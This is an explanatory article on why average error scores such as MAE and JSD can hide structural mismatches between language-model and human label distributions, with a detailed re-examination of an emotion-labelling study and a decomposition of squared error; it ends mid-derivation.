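# Why average error scores can hide mismatches between language-model labels and human labels

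## Human label distributions and the scores that compare them

Large language models now do much of the labelling that used to require people. They mark comments as hateful or harmless, rate the formality of sentences and sort speeches by topic. Before relying on these labels, a careful team has people label a sample of the same items, which may be texts, images or answers, and compares the two sets of labels. The team usually summarises the comparison with an aggregate score, a single number that averages error or distance over all the items.

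Suppose a model has rated 40,000 comments for hostility on a scale from 1 to 5. People also rated 500 of those comments, and the average gap between their ratings and the model's is 0.4 points. Deciding whether the model can replace people on the other 39,500 requires judging whether that gap is small. That depends on how much the comments differ in hostility and how closely people agree about each one, and the average gap doesn't measure either.

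### Why people label the same item differently

Researchers long treated disagreement among annotators as a defect and used the majority label as the gold standard. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named plausible disagreement "human label variation". It arises when a text is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree, or more than one answer is correct. The term excludes mistakes caused by inattention, which count as errors.

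In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow from survey research to model each label as a true value plus three kinds of deviation. The first comes from the item. For example, a reader of "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" may wonder whether the bird or the cage can talk. The second comes from the annotator and persists, as when a person with medical training always labels a claim about vitamin D correctly and a person without it always labels the claim incorrectly. The third is momentary, as when a tired annotator calls the same claim true in the morning and false in the afternoon. With one label per person per item, momentary noise is hard to distinguish from a considered personal reading.

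Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. People disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements could be counted as pure error. Xu and colleagues argue that datasets should preserve variation in labels as a value in itself, because it reflects a plurality of human views. Split votes are useful even to someone who rejects that argument, because they show whether a model can tell a comment that divides people three to two from one they all read alike.

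The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists the task itself as a source of disagreement, alongside the data and the annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 texts from a political science study under a thin codebook. Their agreement was about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They rewrote the codebook with explicit rules for inclusion and mixed cases, coded the same texts again, and reached 0.64. Some of that gain may have come about because they had drafted the rules. But several models, which had only the written rules to go on, also rose to between 0.54 and 0.64 in their agreement with the humans, though two small, older models got worse. Much of the original disagreement evidently came from the instructions. Researchers should fix an unclear codebook before comparing a model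 with people, because otherwise the human labels will reflect the codebook as much as the texts.

### From labels to distributions

A human label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition in predicting annotator disagreement, gives the example of a reply that four people rated 1, 3, 1 and 2 for sarcasm. The reply's distribution is 0.5 for a rating of 1, 0.25 each for 2 and 3, and zero for the rest of the scale. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 give 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.

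When annotators may tick several labels for one item, *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) keeps a separate yes-or-no share for each label, so the shares need not add up to 1. Other analysts rescale the shares to add up to 1, which gives different distances for the same votes.

These shares are estimates. Each annotator is one draw from a larger population of possible annotators, and with five draws a share can only move in steps of 0.2. If the population is evenly split, the standard error of the share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 0.22. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, measured what this does in practice. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Nie and colleagues took items from two standard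 datasets on which the original five annotators had split, with only three behind the majority label, and collected 100 new labels for each. The majority changed in 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from the other. (Those items were the contested ones. As a share of the full datasets the changes come to about 4% and 5%.)

A label distribution from five people can mislead, either by chance or because they understood the task differently from other annotators. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five said it does, compared with seven of the hundred. If the true share were 7%, a panel of five would produce three or more such votes about three times in a thousand, so either this item is a rare accident from a pool of about 10,000 or the two panels understood the task differently.

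A model's distribution can come from three places, and they do not agree with one another.

The first is the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If each label is a single token, the labels' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are the distribution. If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES, which its models split into three and two tokens respectively. Looking only at the first token occasionally picks out the wrong label. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes from earlier work that model probabilities also tend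 to be much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is.

When a provider hides a model's probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. At a temperature of 1, which neither sharpens nor flattens the probabilities, this estimate is unbiased, and *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses it. At other temperatures, the counts estimate the sharpened or flattened probabilities instead. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pools 40 answers per text, ten at each of four temperatures, so its main model distribution is a blend of four distributions.

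The third way is to ask the model what proportion of people would choose each label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this "verbalised" distribution with one built from ten samples, in 120 matched settings. The verbalised distribution was closer to the human shares in 92.5% of the settings, and in 95% it better tracked which items divide people. It predicted the majority label better in only 28%. This weaker result is less surprising given that the model picks the most likely label when sampled but forecasts how people would vote when asked for a distribution.

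### Two kinds of spread

The word "spread" can mean two largely unrelated quantities. Between-item spread is how much scores vary across items. Within-item spread is how much the labels for a single item vary, either among annotators or among a model's repeated answers. Here are three invented comments, each with five human ratings and five model answers.

| Comment | Human ratings | Mean | SD | Model ratings | Mean | SD |
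|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| B | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| C | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 0.75 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

The human means run from 1.6 to 4.2, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.06 across the three comments. The model's means run from 2.8 to 3.2, with an SD of 0.16. The spread ratio, model SD divided by human SD, is 0.15. Because of this compression, the model's means barely separate a mild comment from a hostile one. The model's ratings also vary less than the human ratings within each comment, and all five of its ratings for comment C are 3. "Too little spread" could refer to either fault. Averaging the ratings for each comment removes the within-comment spread, and *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* argues that this makes models trained on such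 averages miscalibrated.

A real model's ratings can vary too little within each item and still differ too much between items. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) asked 217 people in Britain to rate pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word ("tomorrow", "2morrow"). They collected about 22 human ratings per tweet and prompted models about as many times. One question asked how careful the writer seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 varied too little in its answers for the same tweet, with an average standard deviation of 4.0, compared with 18.2 for people. But it reacted too strongly to unconventional spelling, which lowered its carefulness rating by 62 points on average, compared with 42 for people.

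For formality, by contrast, GPT-5's ratings fell by about 38 points on average and the human ratings by about 44, according to Nguyen and Rosseel's table. Yet they describe GPT-5's ratings as far more separated by spelling type than the human ones. The histograms probably look that way because GPT-5's ratings cluster more tightly, with a spread of 6.7 points within a tweet against 17.4 for people.

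Low spread among a model's repeated labels for the same item is not necessarily a defect. Nguyen and Rosseel point out that prompting one model 22 times is more like asking one person 22 times than like asking 22 people, and one person's answers would also vary less.

### The scores

Some scores compare a single number per item, usually the mean rating. Write hᵢ for the human mean on item i, mᵢ for the model's, and n for the number of items. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap:

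MAE = (1/n) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

For the three comments this is (1.2 + 0.2 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.87. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each gap before averaging:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

which gives (1.44 + 0.04 + 1.44) / 3 = 0.97. Correlation leaves the size of the gaps aside and measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. With h̄ and m̄ for the averages over all items, Pearson's version is

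r = Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²]

and comes to 0.28 / 0.52 = 0.54. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks. People order the comments A, B, C from mildest to most hostile and the model orders them A, C, B, for a rank correlation of 0.5. (Three items are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to conclude anything.)

Other scores compare whole distributions, one item at a time, and then average over items. On comment A the human distribution p is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) and the model's distribution q is (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0). Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in share:

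TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ| = ½ (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6

In other words, 60% of the votes would have to change for the distributions to match. Some papers report the sum without the half, under the name Manhattan distance. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the votes would have to travel along the scale. With Pₖ and Qₖ for the running totals of the shares up to label k, and labels one point apart,

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ| = 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1.2

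because 60% of the votes must move two points, from 1 to 3. Leonardelli and colleagues used Manhattan distance for unordered categories and Wasserstein for rating scales, where mistaking a 1 for a 2 is a smaller miss than mistaking it for a 5. Its maximum depends on the length of the scale, so Wasserstein figures from a five-point and an eleven-point task are not comparable.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them. Let a be the average of p and q, here (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0, 0). Then

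JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / aₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / aₖ)

where a label with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The sums are 0.34 and 0.54, so the JSD is 0.44, on a range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Two conventions can upset a comparison between papers. Nie and colleagues use the same three letters for the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.66 here. With natural logarithms in place of base 2, the divergence would be 0.30.

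Entropy describes one distribution on its own, and is a common measure of how divided a panel is:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees. For comment A, it is 1.37 bits for the people's labels and 0.72 for the model's. Entropy does not depend on which label gets which share of the votes. An 80 to 20 vote that a comment is hateful has the same entropy, 0.72 bits, as an 80 to 20 vote that it is harmless. Ni and colleagues make the same point about variance.

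A distributional score depends heavily on how one reads out the model's answer. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models for category probabilities on 3,575 news sentences, each with votes from five people, and computed the mean JSD to those votes twice. It was between 0.13 and 0.16 with the full probabilities. When they kept only each model's top category, it was about twice as high, between 0.26 and 0.30, although the underlying answers were the same. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) obtained one model's distribution over travel destinations in two ways, from repeated single choices and by asking the model to state the distribution, and found a JSD of 0.61 to 0.64 between the two. Interpreting a JSD of 0.5 between a model and people therefore requires knowing how the model's distribution was obtained.

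### Structural mismatch

A mismatch between model and human labels is structural when the errors follow a pattern by category, by region of the scale, or by how much people disagree. Averaging can dilute such a pattern. The mean gap of 0.4 across the 500 comments could come from 450 ordinary comments on which the model is off by 0.2 and 50 threats that it underrates by 2.2. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In the table of three comments, the model overrates A by 1.2 and underrates C by 1.2, so its mean signed error is only 0.07. Similarly, a model can label exactly as many comments "angry" as people do but apply the label to the wrong ones.

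Inoshita and colleagues describe a structural mismatch in emotion labelling, where a model with compressed ratings had the lowest error. Nakamura and colleagues found that models matched human coders less often on texts where the coders disagreed with each other. In the seven of their 14 replicated studies where the human coders agreed best, 13 models matched a held-out coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when they did not. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since a single label cannot match coders who disagree. A pooled agreement rate would depend on how many texts of each kind were in the sample, so a team that validated on easy texts would get a misleadingly high rate.

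## An emotion-rating study in which compressed predictions had the lowest error

In April 2026, Inoshita and colleagues compared human and model labels on two emotion datasets. Of the four models not trained on the task, Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B had the lowest average error on both. They argue that its predictions avoided large errors by staying close to neutral, and that they tracked human judgment no better than the other models' predictions did. Their tables support this explanation for one dataset, but most of the figures for the other contradict it.

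### What they compared

The first dataset, *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), contains 58,000 English Reddit comments that raters labeled with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. The second, *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017), contains about 10,000 English sentences. Five people rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to dominant). The dataset has separate ratings of the writer's emotion and the reader's.

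Inoshita and colleagues gave 2,000 texts from each dataset to GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. All four worked "zero-shot", with instructions but no labelled texts to learn from. Each model answered 40 times per text, for a total of 640,000 answers. For GoEmotions, the study also included a baseline, a version of the older and much smaller language model RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions labels. EmoBank had no such baseline.

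The GoEmotions sample deliberately overrepresents texts with full agreement and texts with none. Every annotator chose the same emotion for a quarter of the texts, and no two annotators shared a label for another quarter. In the full dataset, those groups make up 13.6% and 6.3%. Reweighting the results to match the full dataset does not change the ranking. It moves GPT-5.4-mini's mean JSD from 0.558 to 0.555 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.453 to 0.452.

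### EmoBank: the lowest error and the weakest correlations

| Model | Overall MAE | Valence MAE | Valence r | Arousal MAE | Arousal r | Dominance MAE | Dominance r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.512 | 0.514 | 0.669 | 0.616 | 0.342 | 0.405 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.548 | 0.488 | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.342 | 0.511 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.451 | 0.444 | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.227 | 0.395 | 0.206 |
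| Qwen3-8B | 0.412 | 0.497 | 0.486 | 0.396 | 0.188 | 0.342 | 0.193 |

Someone choosing a model by overall MAE would pick Qwen3-8B, even though its ratings have the weakest Pearson correlation with the human ratings on all three scales. Its ratings are compressed, with standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.34 across the scales, about half the 0.48 to 0.68 of the human ratings. A model whose ratings stay near the middle of the scale seldom makes large errors, even if its ratings barely distinguish calm sentences from excited ones.

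Qwen3-8B's lead in MAE comes mostly from arousal, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the 0.100 points separating it from GPT-5.4-mini overall. On valence, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest error and Qwen3-8B is third of the four models. Qwen3-8B compares somewhat better with the other models on rank correlation than on Pearson correlation. Its gap to GPT-5.4-mini on valence shrinks from 0.18 to under 0.10, and on arousal Llama 3.1 8B drops below Qwen3-8B. So the order of Qwen3-8B's valence ratings is better than the Pearson figure suggests, though still the worst of the four.

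A comparison with human raters shows how little the low error means. Buechel and Hahn measured how far each annotator's ratings lay from the average for the same sentences. For the reader's emotion, the typical gap was 0.441 on arousal and 0.367 on dominance. Qwen3-8B's gaps are 0.396 and 0.342, so its MAE is lower than the average human rater's on both scales. But the human raters' correlations with the average were 0.595 and 0.570, about three times Qwen3-8B's. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover the whole dataset, each person's own rating is part of the average, and people had to pick whole numbers while the models could give answers such as 3.2. Even so, a correlation of 0.19 is too low to justify using the model in place of a human rater.

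Buechel and Hahn had already found a version of this in human ratings. Ratings of the reader's emotion agreed better than ratings of the writer's emotion by correlation (0.634 against 0.605, averaged over the scales) but worse by MAE (0.386 against 0.335). They traced the larger errors to the reader ratings, which tended to be farther from the neutral 3. When a sentence's reader and writer ratings were equally far from neutral, their errors were equal on average.

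*REGARD* (2026) shows a similar mismatch between error and correlation across scales. It compared the average ratings of two model judges with human ratings of 300 texts. The MAE was lowest on arousal, at 0.111, where the correlation was 0.565. On valence, the MAE was higher, at 0.167, but the correlation was also much higher, at 0.845. Comparing only the errors would suggest that the judges are better at rating arousal than valence.

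The EmoBank evidence leaves the cause of Qwen3-8B's lead uncertain. Rating every sentence too high or too low by the same small amount raises MAE without changing correlation. Inoshita and colleagues give standard deviations only for Qwen3-8B and the human raters, and they give no average ratings for any model. Some of the very large arousal errors of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 may therefore come from a constant offset, and Qwen3-8B's lead may come partly from an average closer to the human one, as well as from compression. Either way, the EmoBank results are good evidence for the authors' point that Qwen3-8B's low MAE doesn't show that it follows people's judgments from sentence to sentence.

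### GoEmotions: the same claim on weaker evidence

On GoEmotions, the aggregate score is the mean JSD between the annotators' and the model's label distributions. Qwen3-8B again has the lowest score of the zero-shot models, by a wide margin. Inoshita and colleagues again attribute this to its caution, noting that it chose "neutral" more often than people did. For each label, they subtracted the human rate from the model's, so a positive difference means the model overused the label. They also computed how well the model's rate for each label tracked the human rate across texts.

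| Model | Mean JSD | Entropy correlation | Mean correlation per label | Mean size of rate difference | Rate difference for "neutral" | Sum of the 28 rate differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.033 | −0.122 | +0.570 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 | 0.272 | 0.035 | −0.038 | +0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.051 | −0.143 | +0.996 |
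| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 | 0.324 | 0.018 | +0.161 | +0.122 |

(The last column is a recalculation from their per-label results. GPT-5.4-mini's 28 listed correlations in fact average 0.305, slightly above the printed mean.)

Qwen3-8B tracks the individual emotions better than the other models, which is evidence against the idea that its low JSD comes from defaulting to "neutral". Its mean correlation per label is the highest of the four, and it has a higher correlation than GPT-5.4-mini on 19 of the 28 labels. One of the 19 is "neutral", which Qwen3-8B uses too often but still tracks best, with a correlation of 0.363 compared with 0.177 to 0.295 for the others.

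Qwen3-8B also has the highest entropy correlation, which measures whether a model's answers vary more on texts that divide people, but its confidence interval overlaps almost completely with GPT-5.4-mini's. In their summary table, Inoshita and colleagues name GPT-5.4-mini as best on correlation for both datasets, but their detailed results for GoEmotions contradict this. GPT-5.4-mini clearly leads Qwen3-8B on entropy correlation only at a temperature of 0, with 0.216 against 0.114.

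The breakdown by human agreement also suggests that Qwen3-8B isn't hedging. A model that hedges should do relatively worse on texts where all the annotators agree, since any answer other than theirs adds to its error. Qwen3-8B's lead over GPT-5.4-mini is largest on those texts (an error of 0.314 against 0.448) and smallest on texts where no two annotators agree (0.567 against 0.654). A default to "neutral" could still produce this pattern if annotators had labeled many of the unanimous texts neutral. Counting the labels on those 500 texts would show whether they did.

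The results by temperature are the best evidence for the paper's interpretation. At a temperature of 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, Qwen3-8B's JSD is 0.547 and GPT-5.4-mini's is 0.575. At 0.3, Qwen3-8B's falls to 0.471 while GPT-5.4-mini's hardly changes, and the gap stays at about 0.10 at higher temperatures. Most of Qwen3-8B's lead therefore depends on varying its answers. But its entropy correlation also rises between 0 and 0.3, from 0.114 to 0.209, so the added variation is greater on texts that people disagree about, which wouldn't happen if the model were hedging equally on every text.

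### How many labels each model named

The last column of the table suggests another explanation. If the rates for each text added up to 1 for both people and the model, overusing one label would mean underusing others, and the 28 differences would sum to zero, within a rounding error of at most 0.014. The actual sums range from +0.12 to almost +1.

The rates therefore seem to count labels per answer, without rescaling. If neither the model's nor the human shares were rescaled, GPT-5.4-mini named 0.57 more labels per text than the average annotator. If only the human shares were rescaled, it named 1.57 labels per text. Compared with Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4-mini named about 0.45 more labels per text in either case, and Llama 3.1 8B named almost 0.9 more.

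Extra labels can raise JSD considerably. Suppose all the annotators of a comment chose only "anger". A model that answers "anger" every time has a JSD of 0. A model that answers "anger" and "disapproval" every time has, after rescaling, half its distribution on each, and a JSD of 0.31. If GPT-5.4-mini added one unneeded label on 45% of the unanimous texts and otherwise matched Qwen3-8B, its mean JSD there could rise by up to about 0.14. The actual gap between the models on those texts is 0.134. The 0.14 figure is a generous estimate, because an extra label doesn't raise the JSD of a text the model has already got entirely wrong. Extra labels also can't explain why the gap is so small at a temperature of 0, unless Qwen3-8B's own label counts change with temperature. Still, the number of labels could account for a good part of Qwen3-8B's lead.

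The models also had different instructions from the human raters. Demszky and colleagues told raters to select only the emotions they were reasonably confident about, and to choose "neutral" if they weren't certain of any. Inoshita and colleagues told the models to "select ALL that apply" and to use "neutral" only for texts that express no specific emotion. A model that followed those instructions would name more emotions than the raters and use "neutral" less, as three of the four did. One of the two sample answers in the prompt had two labels, whereas 83% of GoEmotions comments have only one. In tests with Llama 3 models, *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* found that the proportion of answers with several labels roughly followed the proportion among the examples in the prompt.

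In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) found that human annotators also differ in how broadly they apply labels, separately from where they draw the line between emotions. They found this in GoEmotions and two other datasets. A JSD computed on rescaled distributions mixes these two kinds of difference. Anyone validating a model on a task with several labels per item should give the model the annotators' instructions and report the average number of labels alongside the JSD.

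Qwen3-8B's low error score on GoEmotions seems at least partly deserved. It named about as many labels as the annotators did, used most of them at about the right rate, and matched the annotators' labels slightly better than the other models did. Correcting each label's rate afterwards closes nearly two thirds of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-8B, which also suggests that overusing labels raised GPT-5.4-mini's error more than making bold predictions did.

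RoBERTa did far better than any of the zero-shot models, with a mean JSD of 0.299 and an entropy correlation of 0.471. Several things flatter it. It had learned from GoEmotions how many labels the raters tend to use and how readily they choose "neutral", which no zero-shot model could know. Inoshita and colleagues drew their 2,000 texts from the whole dataset and don't mention leaving out the ones it had trained on. They also used its probabilities directly, where the other models' distributions come from counted answers, and the earlier news-sentence results from Wang and Li showed how much full probabilities can lower a JSD. (They describe those probabilities as a single distribution over the 28 labels. The model's developer, SamLowe, in *roberta base go emotions*, describes a separate probability for each label.)

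Training on human labels probably still has a real advantage. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* sorted the GoEmotions labels into seven groups and summed the differences between human and model shares. The sum averaged 1.31 per text for the labels that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote, and 0.63 for a small fine-tuned BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa. For ratings on a scale, *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a multilingual relative of RoBERTa cut the error on valence and arousal by about 46% compared with the best prompted model. That figure is also based on average error, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better tracking.

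### Why some emotions are easier

All four models did much better on some emotions than on others. Correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 for "gratitude" and from 0.51 to 0.66 for "love", but never exceeded 0.18 for "approval" or "realization". Inoshita and colleagues propose that models do well on emotions that people express in distinctive words. Grateful people usually write "thanks", but no particular word marks approval.

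To test this, the researchers gave each emotion a "lexical transparency" score, which averages two measures after putting them on the same scale. The first is the similarity between the emotion's name and the texts people gave that label, measured on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The second is the share of those texts that contain at least one word listed for the emotion in a standard emotion lexicon. Across the 28 labels, the rank correlation between this score and the models' mean correlation with people was 0.51. The models' mean correlation with people was 0.47 for the five most transparent emotions and 0.19 for the five least transparent. Without the rarest labels, the rank correlation was similar (0.47), but the second measure on its own gave only 0.28, which could easily be chance with 28 labels.

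The score doesn't separate the effect of clear wording from the effect of human agreement. Demszky and colleagues found that raters agreed most on "gratitude", "admiration" and "amusement" and least on "grief" and "nervousness". A model's predictions can't correlate well with labels that are mostly noise, however well it interprets the text. Emotions that are clear from the wording may therefore look easy for models partly because people label them consistently.

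The same doubt applies to EmoBank, where Inoshita and colleagues interpret the models' better results on valence as another example of the pattern. *Beyond Text* (2026), a study of emotion in dialogue, also found that prompted GPT models did better on valence than on arousal. Their concordance with human ratings (a correlation that also drops if the averages or spreads differ) was 0.60 to 0.67 on valence and 0.34 to 0.39 on arousal. The human raters also agreed with each other more on valence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68) than on arousal (0.30).

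For EmoBank, we can estimate how much noise could explain. Five people rating at random would each correlate at about 0.45 with their joint average, because that average includes their own ratings. The readers' 0.595 on arousal isn't far above that. It implies that two readers' ratings correlate at only about 0.19 on arousal, compared with 0.43 on valence. If so, a perfect predictor of the underlying human average could reach a correlation with the five-reader average of about 0.74 on arousal and 0.89 on valence. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.34 and 0.67. Noise explains some of the model's drop on arousal, but doesn't explain a good deal of it.

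Models can do much better on arousal with other material. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of a standard set of emotional images correlated with people's ratings at 0.81 for arousal and 0.89 for valence. Large groups of people had rated those images, so the human averages were far less noisy than EmoBank's. Pictures may also convey excitement more plainly than single sentences.

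### Larger and newer models

All four zero-shot models are small, and the two open ones were old when the study came out. No one seems to have directly replicated the study on frontier models, so its results are weak evidence of how well the best current models label emotions.

The study by Ni and colleagues comes closest to a replication with larger models. It turned GoEmotions into three yes-or-no tasks (does a comment express positive, negative or ambiguous emotion?) and tested models, now dated, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Small fine-tuned models still did best on all three tasks. On negative emotion, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.53 for a fine-tuned model and 0.44 for the best prompted one. Larger models generally did better, but size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting disagreement. On a random sample of comments,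 larger models did worse at predicting disagreement about negative emotion.

Low error and strong correlation often go together. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared model scores for clinical communication with average human scores. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.4-mini on both measures, with a correlation of 0.759 against 0.641 and a mean absolute error of 0.106 against 0.140. But the older GPT-5 had a slightly higher correlation (0.773) than GPT-5.4 and a clearly higher error (0.129). The team chose GPT-5.4 as its judge, citing its low error and its results across the different communication skills. That choice is sensible for scores that have to be right in absolute terms, and the small loss in correlation may be due to chance.

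## What mean absolute error and squared error reward

Under both mean absolute error and mean squared error, a rater who is unsure about an item minimizes expected error by giving it a central score. The less the rater can tell about the items, the closer together the best scores are. This makes Qwen3-8B's low error on EmoBank less surprising.

### The best guess for one item

Comment A in the first section had human ratings of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a model has to give it a single score. A score of 1, the median, is off by 0.6 points on average across the five ratings, and a score of 1.6, the mean, is off by 0.72. If we square the gaps before averaging them, the mean has the lower error, at 0.64 against 1.00 for the median.

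The same thing happens with any set of ratings. Raising a guess slightly brings it closer to every rating above it and takes it farther from every rating below it. The total absolute error therefore falls until equal numbers lie on each side, which is the median. For squared error, *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the relevant identity. If the ratings Y have mean μ and variance v, then for any guess e

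E[(Y − e)²] = v + (μ − e)²

The variance is there whatever the guess, and the second term disappears when the guess equals the mean.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) sets out the same rule for forecasters. A forecaster who is unsure of an outcome spreads probability over several values. The median of that distribution minimizes expected absolute error, and the mean minimizes expected squared error. A model that rates a comment is in the same position, because it has to guess what a panel of people will say.

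A language model usually answers with its most likely label, rather than the median or mean of its predicted distribution. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model reads an ambiguous product review and assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. The most likely answer, five stars, has an expected absolute error of 1.8, while the median, three stars, has an expected absolute error of 1.4. The paper also tested Google's PaLM-2 models, now long outdated, on Amazon reviews. Without further training, taking the median of 16 answers reduced the error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest.

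A rater who can't tell the items apart has the same belief about every item, so the best strategy is to give them all the same score. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 6. They also published the human scores: 79 essays got a 1, 267 a 2, 372 a 3, 210 a 4, 62 a 5 and 10 a 6. Giving every essay a 3 would therefore have an MAE of 0.79.

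OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b did worse than a constant score of 3. It matched the human score on 36% of essays and missed by two or more points on 17.9%, so its MAE was at least 0.81. A constant 3 matches on 37% and misses by two or more on 15%. Yet the model's scores reflected something about the essays, since their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.27. This measure of agreement is 0 for any constant score and 1 for a perfect match.

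A forecaster who fully understands a process can have a higher mean absolute error (MAE) than one who always predicts the same number. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and forecast its true expected value each day, while another forecast 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, although the informed forecaster had a much lower squared error. The informed forecaster had reported the mean, but the median minimizes expected absolute error. Reporting the median would have cut the informed forecaster's MAE to 0.86.

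Something similar happened in a real contest to forecast changes in deaths from armed conflict in Africa, which Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*. One of the contest's scores was absolute error plus a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong. A forecast of "no change" everywhere beat every entry on this score. Bracher and colleagues showed that forecasters often improve this score by predicting smaller changes than they expect. Most entrants had instead tuned their models for squared error, on which "no change" did far worse than the organisers' combined forecast (0.800 against 0.559).

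### Three sources of squared error

To see how much compression a score rewards, it helps to split the squared error into parts. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, did this for models of river flow. Write s_m and s_h for the standard deviations of the model's and the human scores across items, r for their Pearson correlation, and m̄ and h̄ for their averages. Then

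MSE = 2·s_m·s_h·(1 − r) + (s_m − s_h)² + (m̄ − h̄)²

The first term comes from imperfect correlation, the second from the wrong spread and the third from bias, meaning scores that are too high or too low on average. To derive them, start with the mean squared gap, which is the variance of the gaps plus the square of the average gap. The variance of the gaps is s_m² + s_h² − 2·r·s_m·s_h, and adding and subtracting 2·s_m·s_h splits it into the first two terms.

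For the three invented comments in the first section, the terms are 0.16, 0.81 and 0.004. Most of the MSE of 0.97 comes from the model's lack of spread.

The first term has the model's own spread in it. A model can make that term smaller by tracking people better, or simply by varying its scores less. The second term pushes the other way, since it grows as the model's spread falls below the human spread. To find the balance, divide everything by the human variance. With k for the spread ratio s_m / s_h, and b for the bias in units of the human standard deviation,

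MSE / s_h² = 1 + k² − 2kr + b²

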